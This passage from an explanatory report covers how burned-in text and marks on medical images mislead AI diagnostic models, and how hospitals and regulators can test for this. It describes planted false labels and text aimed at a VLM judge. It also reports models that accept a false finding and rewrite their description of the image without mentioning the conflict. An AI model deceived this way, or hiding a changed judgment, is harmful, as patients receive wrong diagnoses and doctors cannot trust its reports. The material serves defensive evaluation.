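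The field can also be wrong. Nagy, Janisch and colleagues (2022), in *A pediatric wrist trauma X-ray dataset (GRAZPEDWRI-DX) for machine learning*, called it "routinely inaccurate" in 20,327 X-rays from a hospital in Graz, Austria. Text appeared in 99.74% of those images, usually just an "L" or an "R". The team checked every image by eye and masked only 97 to protect privacy. Even if the field were accurate, it would be little help in finding a misleading word, since nearly every image would be marked "YES".

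Deleting metadata is safer than trusting it. *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group* (2023) recommends using the DICOM standard's list of fields to remove or replace. By default, these include names, dates, manufacturers' private fields and all free-text descriptions, which would include a diagnosis typed by staff. An optional setting removes only the identifying parts of the descriptions, so a false diagnosis could remain.

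Saving an image in another format doesn't reliably remove its metadata. The Task Group warns that some conversion tools copy metadata into the new file, and that compressed image data can also contain metadata. File names can carry information too. Nagy and colleagues converted their X-rays to ordinary picture files with name endings such as "WRI-L1_F010", which indicates the left wrist of a ten-year-old girl. That ending is harmless, but a name like "melanoma_017" might influence the diagnosis if an online service passes file names to its model. Random file names avoid this problem.

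Display layers are easier to handle than text burned into the pixels. According to the DICOM standard, deleting all graphics and annotations stored outside the pixels may be more practical than deciding which to keep. The standard also prohibits hiding burned-in text under a black box stored only as a display layer. The receiving system may ignore the box, in which case the model would read the text underneath while the radiologist saw a black rectangle.

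### Finding text in the pixels

De-identification tools usually process burned-in text in four steps:

1. A detector draws a box around each piece of text.
2. OCR reads what is in the box.
3. A program decides whether the text identifies the patient.
4. The software paints over the boxes that do.

Some de-identification tools leave the word "benign" in an image because they remove only text that appears to identify the patient. The tool in *Deep classification algorithm for De-identification of DICOM medical images* (2025) compares burned-in text with sensitive values in the file's metadata to find the patient's name or number. *A Hybrid AI-based and Rule-based Approach to DICOM De-identification* (2025) describes a tool that fills a text box with a neighbouring pixel's colour only if the text inside looks like a patient identifier. Johnson and colleagues deliberately kept text that radiologists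 need, such as labels showing the patient's orientation.

Recent evaluations show how much text these tools miss. Truong, Jimenez Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Selection of Large Multimodal Models as Engines*, tested VLMs on the third step, and sometimes the second, using 1,000 radiology images with artificial text and 550 on which viewing software had overlaid metadata. Kline, Gaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Redaction to Restoration*, built a tool that skips the third step and removes all text, and tested it on 29,876 medical images with invented patient details. Nagy and colleagues trained a text detector on their own wrist X-rays and tested it on 1,000 others.

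| Tool | What it had to find | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues, GPT-4o | Identifying text | 0.7% to 2.3% |
| Truong and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Identifying text | 1.2% to 3.3% |
| Truong and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Identifying text | 4.7% to 15.7% |
| Kline and colleagues | All text | 6.1% |
| Nagy and colleagues | All text | 1.3% |

The results in the first three rows don't apply to a printed diagnosis, because those tools leave it in place even when they work perfectly. The last row probably overstates how well the detector would work at other hospitals, because it was trained on more than 15,000 X-rays of the same kind. Kline and colleagues trained their detector on photographs of words in everyday settings, and about 15% of what it removed should have stayed.

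Roughly 12% of slides in the pathology archives had readable text. If each of those slides had one note, a 6.1% miss rate would leave text on about 7 slides in every 1,000 after cleaning, compared with 120 before. The real number would probably be higher, because pathologists' notes are often handwritten, small and tilted, all of which the Task Group lists as hard to detect.

Another advantage of removing all text is that the tool doesn't have to read it correctly. In Truong and colleagues' comparison, the common OCR program EasyOCR made errors in 29% of words and GPT-4o in 3%. One system read the date 20160730 as 28168730, an error that can make a date look like a harmless study number. A tool that masks every text box would have removed it anyway. The DICOM standard allows this approach, with the caveat that it may also remove useful annotations.

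Selective removal can leave identifying text on an image and delete text that should stay. *Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge* (2025) describes a contest in which software deleted a patient's last name but left the first name, and also deleted "SEMI-UPRIGHT", which describes the patient's position. The contest had too few images with burned-in names to rank the tools on this task. In *Image deidentification in the XNAT ecosystem* (2025), one participating team estimated its overall score at 99.81%, even though its software had left burned-in identifiers on some images. A hospital choosing a tool should therefore ask for its results on burned-in text alone.

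Deliberate attacks are harder to catch than ordinary captions, because an attacker can choose text that the VLM can read but the detector is likely to miss. The XNAT team says low-contrast and partly hidden text are particularly hard to detect, and Paul and colleagues' detector caught 83% of skin photographs with faint text. An attack using text that faint can still work, as it did on GPT-4o in the oncology study. Truong and colleagues used a VLM to judge the text, which could give an attacker a second target, since the text might instruct that VLM to leave it in place. They did not test this.

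### Filling the space where a mark was

After finding a mark, the software has to replace it with something. *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images* (Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared six ways of doing this. The researchers trained an image classifier to recognise whether a scan showed the fetal head, the abdomen, the thigh bone or something else. All 2,830 training images had captions or calipers, which the scanner drew in yellow, so the team could find them by colour.

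Two of the six replacements were a black box and random noise. Interpolation and fast marching filled the gap from the surrounding pixels, while two neural networks, a U-Net and a GAN, generated an image without marks. The table shows average accuracy over ten training runs.

| Replacement | Images with marks | Images without marks | Images from another country, without marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 85.6% | 80.5% |
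| Black box | 96.3% | 91.7% | 79.2% |
| Random noise | 95.8% | 92.9% | 80.6% |
| Interpolation | 96.1% | 93.7% | 80.3% |
| Fast marching | 96.7% | 93.8% | 80.8% |
| GAN | 95.9% | 92.7% | 80.4% |
| U-Net | 96.5% | 93.8% | 79.4% |

On local images without marks, every method raised accuracy by at least six percentage points, and simple filling worked as well as the neural networks. The black box helped least. Mikolaj and colleagues point out that the boxes still show where the calipers were, and the layout of calipers differs between a thigh bone and a head. Part of the remaining gap may come from image quality, because sonographers tend to measure on their best images.

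None of the methods improved accuracy on the foreign images. Those scans included earlier pregnancies and a different mix of other body parts, so marks may not have been the main problem. In a second experiment, 23% of the training images had no marks to begin with. That alone raised accuracy on the foreign images from 80.5% to 84.7%, and each of the six removal methods then lowered it, to between 80.9% and 83.1%. The drop was statistically significant only for the black box and the U-Net. Developers who can get some unmarked training images may gain more from them than from better software for erasing marks.

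Image generators can now fill the gaps more convincingly. Kline and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2, a general image generator, without further training on medical images, and kept the original image outside the masked area. They then tested whether a classifier could still tell CT, MRI, X-ray and ultrasound apart. A classifier can pass that test even if the generator has painted over a tumour. Gurram and colleagues deliberately used software to replace lesions with matching tissue, which shows the danger of doing so by accident. For diagnosis, a plain patch is safer in one respect, because a doctor can see that something is missing.

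### Switching off the ability to read

Another approach leaves the image alone and changes the model. Hufe and colleagues, who traced CLIP's sensitivity to text to a small share of its attention heads, also tested what happens when those heads are off. Their method is called Dyslexify:

1. Add words to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and score each head by how much of its attention falls on them:

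   score = sum over all photographs of (attention on patches with text / attention on all patches).

2. Switch off the heads one at a time, starting with the highest score. Keep a head off only if this improves accuracy on images with false labels.
3. Stop when switching off another head would cost a percentage point of accuracy on clean images, or when ten heads in a row bring no improvement.

A head that is switched off no longer contributes to the summary vector that CLIP compares with the candidate labels. The rest of the model stays the same, with no retraining. Hufe and colleagues applied this method to WhyLesionCLIP, the skin lesion model, on four sets of images.

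| Image set | Clean, original model | Clean, Dyslexify | False label, original model | False label, Dyslexify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 84.1% | 84.4% | 62.1% | 81.4% |
| ISIC2019 | 77.8% | 77.5% | 55.2% | 70.9% |
| BCN20k | 32.0% | 32.5% | 19.7% | 26.5% |
| HAM10k | 35.7% | 40.2% | 19.5% | 24.4% |

Dyslexify recovered 88% of the lost accuracy on the Melanoma images but only 31% on HAM10k, where the model had to choose among seven diagnoses. The team selected the heads using ISIC2019, which includes images from BCN20k and HAM10k, so only the Melanoma images could be an independent test.

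The team also compared WhyLesionCLIP with WhyXrayCLIP, a similar encoder for X-rays. Small classifiers identified the added words more accurately from the X-ray encoder's vectors than from the other encoder's. (A heading on the paper's figure states the reverse, but the caption and text agree.) Hufe and colleagues suggest that the X-ray encoder learned to represent text because so many of its training images had "R" side markers. If so, these ordinary markers may make X-ray models more vulnerable to false labels. However, the experiment shows only that the vectors contain information about the words. The team did not report whether false labels changed the encoder's diagnoses.

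Dyslexify impairs reading, as intended, and lowered accuracy by 8 to 30 percentage points in a test with pictures of single words. This would be a serious loss for a model that needs to read a scale or a caption, but it matters little for one that only classifies skin lesions.

Dyslexify has a more basic limitation for VLMs because it leaves the encoder's vectors for individual patches unchanged. Many VLMs, including LLaVA, use these vectors and not just the summary vector, so a word could still reach the language model. The method looks more suitable for tools like the retrieval tool in Paul and colleagues' agent, which represents each photograph as a single vector, but nobody appears to have tried it there.

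In a comparison by Hufe and colleagues, blurring the text worked better than Dyslexify. They used an OCR program to find words on everyday photographs and blurred them. Across five sizes of CLIP, blurring raised accuracy on photographs with false labels from 47–62% to 69–81%, higher than with Dyslexify in every case. Accuracy on clean photographs changed by less than 0.3 points. Dyslexify's practical advantage is that a developer applies it once, while the text detector has to run on every image.

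### What removal costs

A mirrored X-ray of a left wrist looks like a right wrist, and the side marker may be the only thing in the picture that reveals the error. Software could take the side from the metadata instead, but Johnson and colleagues show an example from their collection in which the metadata give the wrong orientation. They also explain that X-ray equipment burns in its text before the image reaches the archive, so there is no clean original from which to recover the tissue under the text.

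Other images depend on their captions. It can be hard to tell which organ a single ultrasound frame shows without a label, and a measurement is useless without its scale. Some archived files contain only text, such as tables of measurements or radiation doses.

Kline and colleagues warn that models may use the black boxes left by masking as shortcuts. If pathologists write mostly on slides with cancer, a classifier trained on masked slides can learn to associate the masks with cancer, just as other classifiers learned to associate surgical ink with it. Masking the same areas on every image from a given device, whether or not they contain text, can avoid this. The Task Group describes older tools that used such templates. They work for text in a fixed corner, but not for a note that could be anywhere.

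Text detectors miss marks that contain no words. Removing these marks requires a separate detector for each kind, because the colour search that found yellow calipers would not find purple ink on skin.

### Keeping the text but not trusting it

A hospital could avoid some of these losses by keeping the text but separating it from the image. Kline and colleagues' tool saves the text it removes to a separate file for users to consult later. The developers did this for privacy and convenience, but a hospital could also give the file to the model, with a label stating that the text is unverified. This would be consistent with *OCR-Mediated Modality Dominance in Vision-Language Models*, which warns that a system should treat text in an image as untrusted input.

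The label alone probably wouldn't be enough, since most of the VLMs in Deng and colleagues' test often followed false typed text despite a warning. It would be safer to have the model diagnose the masked image and store its answer before it sees the text. Software could then compare that answer with the text and send conflicts to a doctor. Sakib and colleagues' defence for written records also worked by judging the suspicious passage separately. No published study seems to have tested this arrangement on medical images. A model that reads tissue poorly would also raise many false alarms about correct notes.

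Software could also block all text except a short list of expected entries, such as "L", "R" and "supine". Johnson and colleagues similarly used lists of approved terms to clean metadata. Allowing only approved terms is safer than blocking forbidden ones, because a false diagnosis can be worded in too many ways to list. However, this method would still let through an incorrect "L".

| Remedy | Evidence | What can still mislead the model |
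|---|---|---|
| Delete metadata and rename files | Apparently untested against false diagnoses | Anything in the pixels |
| Mask identifying text | Misses 1% to 16% of it | A printed diagnosis |
| Mask all text | Misses 1% to 6% in the tests above | Faint text, handwriting, wordless marks |
| Dyslexify | Recovers 31% to 88% of lost accuracy on skin images | Text that reaches a VLM through patch vectors |
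| Pass text separately as unverified | Apparently untested on medical images | False text the model chooses to believe |
| Warn the model in the prompt | Almost no effect on pathology slides, partial recovery on brain MRI | Most false labels |

Masking all text has better support than warning the model in the prompt, although most of that evidence concerns text detection rather than the resulting diagnoses. Masking suits skin photographs best, since they rarely need writing, and a clinic could retake a photograph that has some. On pathology slides, cropping to the tissue would remove notes in the margin, but not ink that runs across the specimen. Ultrasound is the hardest case, because the caption and calipers often lie on top of the anatomy. If the machine can save the frame before the sonographer adds them, the model can use that copy while the doctor keeps the annotated one.

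## How a hospital can test a model before and during use

To find out whether masking or any other remedy leads to correct diagnoses, a hospital has to test it on its own images, with the kinds of marks its own staff make. An audit could follow this order:

1. Count the overlays in a random sample of local images.
2. Make several versions of each test case that differ only in the overlay.
3. Send every version through the whole system, exactly as doctors will use it.
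4. Compare the answers case by case.
5. Check the results against limits set in advance.
6. Repeat the test after every update.

### Counting the overlays

For each sampled image, staff should record whether it has text, whether the text states a diagnosis, whether that diagnosis is right, and whether there are arrows or other non-text marks. Counting text without checking what it says can greatly overstate the risk. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 screen 13,940 images from medical exam questions, it found 5,645 instances of leftover text and 4,970 of arrows or other added marks. The text gave away the answer or strongly hinted at it in only 65 cases.

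If 12% of a hospital's images have readable text, a random sample of 400 will usually give an estimate within about three percentage points of that, and a sample of 100 within about six. The sample should include only one image per patient and cover every scanner and department, since their marks can differ. Images from a teaching collection are unsuitable because people often annotate those more heavily.

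### Six versions of each case

| Version | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Clean | The model's accuracy without help or interference |
| True label | How much a label can inflate the score |
| False label | How often a label overturns a correct answer |
| Neutral text of the same size, in the same place | Whether any text disturbs the model, whatever it says |
| Wordless mark, such as a pen circle or arrow | Whether the model reacts to marks that OCR cannot find |
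| False label, then masked | Whether the hospital's remedy restores the clean result |

The best starting images are ones that never had a mark, because painting out an old mark can damage the image of the tissue underneath. The added text should look like the hospital's own notes, including the handwriting, abbreviations and smudges. The test set needs both healthy and diseased patients, or a model that always reports disease will score well.

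*MC-CXR* offers a good rule for choosing the false label. Every misleading version of a case should use the same plausible wrong finding, one that does not appear in the patient's report. If the model then names exactly that disease, the error can be traced to the label. A specialist should also check the diagnoses used as correct answers. Without the radiologist's corrections in that study, a model that read every X-ray perfectly would have appeared wrong about one time in nine.

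### Testing the whole system

The test has to include every step between the image archive and the model's answer: the export from the viewer, any cropping or resizing, the hospital's own prompt, and the form the model fills in. Even rewording the prompt can change the answers. Restrepo and colleagues worded the same question in four ways and measured the agreement among each model's answers using Fleiss' kappa, which was 0.762 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.753 for GPT-5, but 0.420 for MedGemma 1.5 and 0.046 for the open model Janus-Pro. A vendor's results with one prompt may therefore not hold for another.

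Testers should also save the exact image that reaches the model and check that the label is still legible. In the pilot by Roy and colleagues, the model received a tool's false finding only if it called the tool, which Claude Sonnet 5 did in 8 of 15 cases. The main analysis counted the other seven as successful resistance, which gave an error rate of 20%. Among the eight cases in which the model received the finding, the rate was 37.5%. If a hospital system crops out a label, this protects the patient only until someone changes the cropping.

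A companion test needs no overlays. The hospital can exchange X-rays between patients, as Lotfinia and colleagues did, and calculate

use of the image = share of correct answers changed by an opposite-diagnosis X-ray − share changed by a same-diagnosis X-ray.

The result is zero for a model that gives the same answer for every image. It was 30.9 percentage points for Gemma 4, 1.4 for Mistral Small 4 and 41.8 for the image classifier. Replacing the X-ray with visual noise is a less informative test. The three VLMs that used the image never reported a finding in noise or in a photograph of a cat, but this shows only that they can distinguish a chest X-ray from other kinds of image.

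### The label-following rate

The skin study had no true labels, so its label-following rate had to come from the clean and false-label results. With both kinds of label, the calculation is simpler. Under the same assumptions as before, accuracy with false labels is (1 − λ)*a*, where λ is the label-following rate and *a* the clean accuracy. With true labels, the copied answers are right too, so

accuracy with true labels = λ + (1 − λ)*a*

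and the difference between the two accuracies is λ.

Suppose a hypothetical model is right on 80% of clean images, 86% of images with true labels and 56% of images with false labels. Its label-following rate is 86 − 56 = 30%, so the other 70% of its answers are based on the image alone. When the labels are false, all the correct answers come from that 70%, so the model's accuracy when it isn't following the label is 56/70 = 80%. This matches its accuracy on clean images, which confirms that the figures are consistent.

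The results of Clusmann and colleagues on pathology slides show how well this works on real models:

| Test | True label | False label | Label-following rate | Clean accuracy implied | Clean accuracy measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, logos | 90% | 7% | 83% | 41% | 43% |
| Claude 3 Opus, logos | 90% | 9% | 81% | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4o, pen labels | 84% | 0% | 84% | 0% | 43% |

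The formula fits Claude 3.5 Sonnet well but not GPT-4o. If GPT-4o had judged the tissue in the remaining 16% of cases as well as it judged clean slides, it would have been right on about 7% of the slides with false labels, or nine of 126 answers, but it got none right. One possible reason is that it sometimes misread the label, which would produce a wrong answer whether the label was true or false. The false tumour stages were at least two steps from the truth, so misreading a false label by one stage could not have produced the right answer. Chance may also explain the result, since there were only 42 slides. So 84% is the estimated share of cases in which GPT-4o's answer depended on whether the label was true, but the other 16% were not sound readings of the tissue.

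The difference still equals λ if the model relies on labels mainly in hard cases, as long as it relies on them in the same cases with both kinds of label. The implied clean accuracy will then be inaccurate, because the cases the model classifies without relying on labels are easier than average. This would fit the Claude 3 Opus results, though with 30 slides the match may not mean much.

A model that notices conflicts is harder to measure, because it follows false labels less often than true ones. The difference is then a weighted average,

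(1 − *a*) × rate for true labels + *a* × rate for false labels.

Suppose a model is 80% accurate on images without text labels. When a label contradicts the answer it would otherwise give, the model switches to the label's answer 50% of the time if the label is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Its accuracy would then be 90% with true labels and 64% with false ones. That 26-point difference overstates the danger, because false labels lower accuracy by only 16 points from the 80% baseline. A hospital should therefore report the accuracy lost to false labels alongside the label-following rate.

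### How many cases are enough

Every version shows the same patient, so the right comparison is between pairs. McNemar's test uses only the cases whose result changed. If the label had no effect, changes from right to wrong would be as likely as changes from wrong to right.

Roy and colleagues used this test to compare the two sources of their false finding. Claude Opus 5 gave up nine correct answers when the finding came from a radiologist but not when it came from a tool, and never the reverse. The chance of nine coin tosses all landing the same way is 2 × (½)⁹, or 0.0039. Five changes in one direction give 0.063 and six give 0.031, so the test needs at least six changes to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. It needs more when several models or label types are tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had six changes, all in one direction, but its result was no longer significant after correcting for testing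 four models.

Suppose a false label changes 10% of a model's answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. If the hospital tests each image with and without the label, it would need about 145 pairs for an 80% chance of a significant result. If it used separate groups of patients for the clean and labeled images, and accuracy on clean images was 80%, it would need about 450 patients in each group.

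Showing that a label has almost no effect takes more cases than showing that it has an effect. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. If a hospital sees no failures in 300 cases, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. With no failures in 30 cases, the upper limit is about 10%. A single failure in 300 cases gives an upper limit of about 1.6%.

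Only cases that the model got right on the clean image can count towards the rate of overturned answers, so a model with 80% clean accuracy needs about 375 cases to provide 300. Repeated runs on one image count as a single case. Wang and colleagues ran each question 10 or 20 times in their paired tests, but averaged the answers before calculating the uncertainty. The bound also applies only to the kinds of label tested, so 300 cases with crisp printed words are little evidence about faint text or handwriting.

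### How true labels inflate a validation

The audit also helps with interpreting accuracy figures that the hospital already has. If a share *s* of the test images have the correct diagnosis written on them, then

measured accuracy = *a* + *s*λ(1 − *a*).

The model in the pathology example is right on half of all clean slides, and 12% of the test slides have true labels. If it follows 90% of the labels instead of all of them, its measured accuracy is 0.50 + 0.12 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.554, or 55.4%. That is only slightly better than 50%, but the average can hide a larger distortion. If half the slides show cancer and staff write only on those, then 24% of the cancer slides have a label. Measured sensitivity rises from 50% to 60.8% while specificity stays the same, so the model appears to have become better at finding cancer.

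Labels may well inflate a model's score more often than they cause wrong diagnoses, because most labels are correct. In a set of 1,000 slides, 120 might carry a written diagnosis that is right 95% of the time. The model above would get about 51 slides right only because it copied the label, and about three wrong. A model with a clean accuracy of 90% would get about ten right and five wrong because of the label, so the two problems are closer in size for a good model.

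A wrong diagnosis can be noticed when a doctor disagrees or the patient returns, but a correct answer copied from text on the image looks like a success. The harm comes later, when the hospital uses the model on new slides that nobody has written on yet and its accuracy falls to 50%. The simplest precaution is to report accuracy separately for images with and without text, and to repeat the validation with the text masked.

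### Setting limits and repeating the test

There appears to be no accepted limit for label-following, so a hospital has to choose its own before it sees the results. It can estimate the harm from accidental labels. In the invented example, false labels cut accuracy from 80% to 56%, a loss of 24 percentage points. If a hospital reads 20,000 images a year and one in 500 has a false diagnosis on it, the labels would cause about ten additional errors a year. The hospital can't make this estimate for planted text, because an attacker chooses how many images to alter and which ones, so the limit for planted text has to apply to the label-following rate itself.

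The whole confidence interval for the label-following rate should be within the limit, not just the best estimate. If the measured rate is 30% on 300 cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 25% to 35%. It also makes sense to limit how much masking may reduce accuracy on clean images, because otherwise a hospital could meet the first limit with a tool that covers up the disease.

An update can improve a model's accuracy while making it easier to mislead. In Restrepo and colleagues' test, MedGemma 1.5 scored slightly higher than its predecessor without distracting reports (85% against 84%) but lower with them (71% against 80%). A hospital that checked only ordinary accuracy would have seen a small improvement. Hospitals should keep their test sets private, so that the images don't end up in training data, and rerun the tests whenever the model, the prompt or the image software changes.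 Their contracts with suppliers should require notice of such changes.

Between updates, the hospital could take a random sample of each month's images that contain text and send the model both the original and a copy with the text masked. This doesn't require knowing the correct diagnosis, because any systematic difference between the answers must come from the text or the masking. Sending the original twice shows how often the answer changes by chance, and masking an equal area elsewhere in the image shows how much the masking itself affects the answer.

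### What a doctor's review can catch

Experiments with deliberately wrong AI advice give mixed support for the idea that such testing is less urgent when a doctor checks the model's answers. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

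| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Other studies found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, wrong feedback lowered the accuracy of people reading X-rays by 4.8 percentage points overall and 9.6 points among students. Training in AI use doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They scored 84.9% on written cases when ChatGPT's advice was unaltered and 73.3% when the researchers inserted errors into its advice for half the cases.

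Wrong advice was much more common in these experiments than it would be with a good product. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, about one in 44. Doctors have good reason to trust such a system, and that trust may make its rare errors harder to catch.

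Asking the model to explain itself is not a dependable remedy. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases, some with help from GPT-4. Those who saw its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helps doctors spot the model's errors, but their figures don't support this well. Doctors gave the model's wrong diagnosis 30% of the time when they saw the reasoning and 25% to 31% when they saw only a diagnosis. When they saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, they gave the model's wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. These rates are rough because GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format. *Performance of Large Language Models in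 Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect of a biased answer.

A model's explanation can also hide the source of an error. In Roy and colleagues' pilot, Claude Opus 5 first wrote that both halves of the diaphragm kept their normal dome shape. After receiving a false claim attributed to a radiologist, it wrote that the same X-ray showed a loss of that shape. A doctor who read only the final answer would have seen a confident description of the image, with no sign that the model had first described it differently. The researchers used a language model to label the explanations, and by its labels, models that accepted the false finding almost never mentioned a conflict.

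Unlike the readers in these experiments, doctors reviewing an answer distorted by an overlay may see the label and realise what happened. But the label can influence them too, as an earlier diagnosis influenced the skin pathologists in Elmore's trial, and they cannot see text added between the archive and the model. No published experiment seems to have tested how often doctors catch a model's error when they can also see the misleading label. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that nobody has yet exposed sonographers to deliberately wrong AI suggestions during live scanning, although captions and calipers are most common in ultrasound.

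Review is likely to work better if the doctor records a diagnosis and planned treatment before seeing the model's answer. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that breast imaging trainees in a simulation changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly. After the doctor has recorded both, the software could show the exact image that the model received, with any text highlighted. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* considers young pathologists the most vulnerable and recommends showing confidence measurements. Such measurements would not have helped with the false labels on skin images, where the models' stated confidence barely fell or even rose.

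### VSF-Med as a ready-made test

A hospital that doesn't want to build its own test could use *VSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2025), open-source software that generates more than 30,000 altered test cases from 5,000 chest X-ray studies. Two language models, GPT-4o-mini and a version of Claude, rate each answer from 0 to 4 on eight kinds of vulnerability, such as following planted instructions, revealing private data or giving unsafe medical advice. The total score runs from 0 to 32.

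VSF-Med does not test whether a model follows a label written on the image, which is the main fault an overlay audit looks for. None of its images has a readable diagnosis, true or false, so it can't produce a label-following rate. Its misleading text is in the typed request, and it alters the images with noise, patterns, hidden data and 5 to 20 randomly placed arrows. Scattered arrows are a poor substitute for a single arrow that points to the wrong place. The software also covers only frontal chest X-rays.

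The scoring is another weakness. When a test case has a known diagnosis, a hospital can check the model's answer against it without using a language model as a judge. Sadanandan and Behzadan first report that the two judges' ratings correlated above 0.82 on every scale, then give correlations from 0.22 to 0.76. They also report average differences between the judges of 3.06 to 6.32 points on a scale from 0 to 4, where the largest possible difference is 4. The paper gives 0.85 as the minimum similarity between original and altered images in one place and as the maximum in another.

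The results are in standard deviations, so a hospital can use them to compare models but not to tell how many patients would get a wrong diagnosis. A hospital could still use VSF-Med's typed attacks as a supplement, or adapt its code to generate labeled images, but a good score would not justify skipping the matched versions.

### What reporting guidelines ask about annotations

Hospitals could skip some of this work if published studies reported the overlays in their test images. The main checklist for the field, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM), dates from 2020 and was updated in 2024. It covers how researchers prepared and de-identified the images and who made the annotations. But CLAIM mainly uses "annotations" to mean the diagnoses or outlines that experts supply as the reference standard, not marks visible in the images. It has no separate item for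 burned-in text or pen marks, so a study can follow it without mentioning that the correct diagnosis was written on some of the images.

CONSORT-AI, a 2020 guideline for reporting clinical trials of AI, recommends that researchers report the model version, how they selected input data and handled poor-quality data, and any analysis of the model's errors. Researchers could mention overlays under several of these items, but again no item specifically calls for this.

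Wang and colleagues suggest that developers of medical image benchmarks publish results from tests with the image or the question removed, along with a record of known cues and remaining risks. For overlays, a study would need only a few more lines to report how many test images had text or marks, how many of those stated the diagnosis, whether the researchers masked the overlays, and the model's accuracy with and without them.

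## What medical device regulators ask for

A regulator can demand evidence from a device's maker before a hospital chooses and tests the product. No rule in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom appears to specifically require makers to test the effect of text in images. General duties on performance and security still cover it, and which duty applies depends partly on how the text got into the image.

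Misleading text can get into an image by accident, as when a pathologist writes the wrong tumour stage on a slide and the scanner captures the note. It can also be part of an attack, as when an intruder adds the word "benign" to a melanoma image on its way from the archive to the model.

### When image software is a device in the United States

American law treats software as a medical device if the maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, as Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* explains. In 2016 Congress exempted some programs that support doctors' decisions. One condition, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), is that the software must not be intended to "acquire, process or analyze a medical image". A program that reads a typed pathology report might therefore be exempt, but one that diagnoses from a scanned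 slide with the same words on it is not.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) updated its interpretation of this exemption in January 2026 in *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The update may help language models that work on text. It changes little for imaging, according to the researcher Bill Lotter, quoted in Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, because software that analyses images directly is still a device.

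### What the FDA asks for now

The FDA's main document on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft, dated January 2025 and marked "Not for implementation". Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has made finishing it a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The final version will still only make recommendations. According to the draft's text, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, the word "should" in FDA guidance marks a suggestion.

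The draft asks makers to explain where their data came from, show that the data represent the intended patients, and report performance in subgroups, usually defined by patient age, sex or scanner. Makers could treat images with writing on them as another subgroup, which would show whether correct labels had inflated the score. This would reveal little about the effect of incorrect notes, because an ordinary archive contains too few of them.

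Cybersecurity rules are stricter because Congress wrote some of them into law. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, passed in December 2022, covers "cyber devices". The American Hospital Association's *FDA updates cybersecurity guidance for medical device makers* (2023) describes these as devices that can connect to the internet and be vulnerable to attack. Makers must provide reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. Blue Goat Cyber, which sells security services to device makers, notes that makers also need a list of software components and a plan for handling vulnerabilities after sale.

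The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) advises makers on meeting these duties. According to Blue Goat Cyber, it recommends threat models that cover trust boundaries, the points where data enter a system from a less trusted one. The connection between a hospital's image archive and an outside company's VLM is such a point. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* adds that makers must address authenticity (that data come from their stated source) and integrity (that nobody has altered them).

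The planted label fits these rules well. Changing an image in transit breaches its integrity, and the January 2025 draft lists "model evasion", in which an attacker crafts an input to make the model err, among seven examples of AI risks that cyberattacks can affect. But a maker could meet the integrity objective and leave the model as easy to mislead as before. If the scanner digitally signs each file, software can detect any later change to it. The signature will still be valid if someone stuck a false label on the glass slide before scanning, or if the slide carries a pathologist's mistaken note.

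According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, a maker that plans to update its device can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes and how the maker will assess them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each. The FDA's current final guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

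Such a plan protects against overlays only if its tests include them. MedGemma 1.5, for example, was slightly more accurate than its predecessor on ordinary cases but easier to distract. A plan is also of limited use when the device runs on another company's VLM, because that company may change the model on its own schedule.

### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate devices that generate text or images, including VLMs. The agency states that its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, does not set out proposed or final expectations about evidence, but the paper is still the best indication of where American rules may go.

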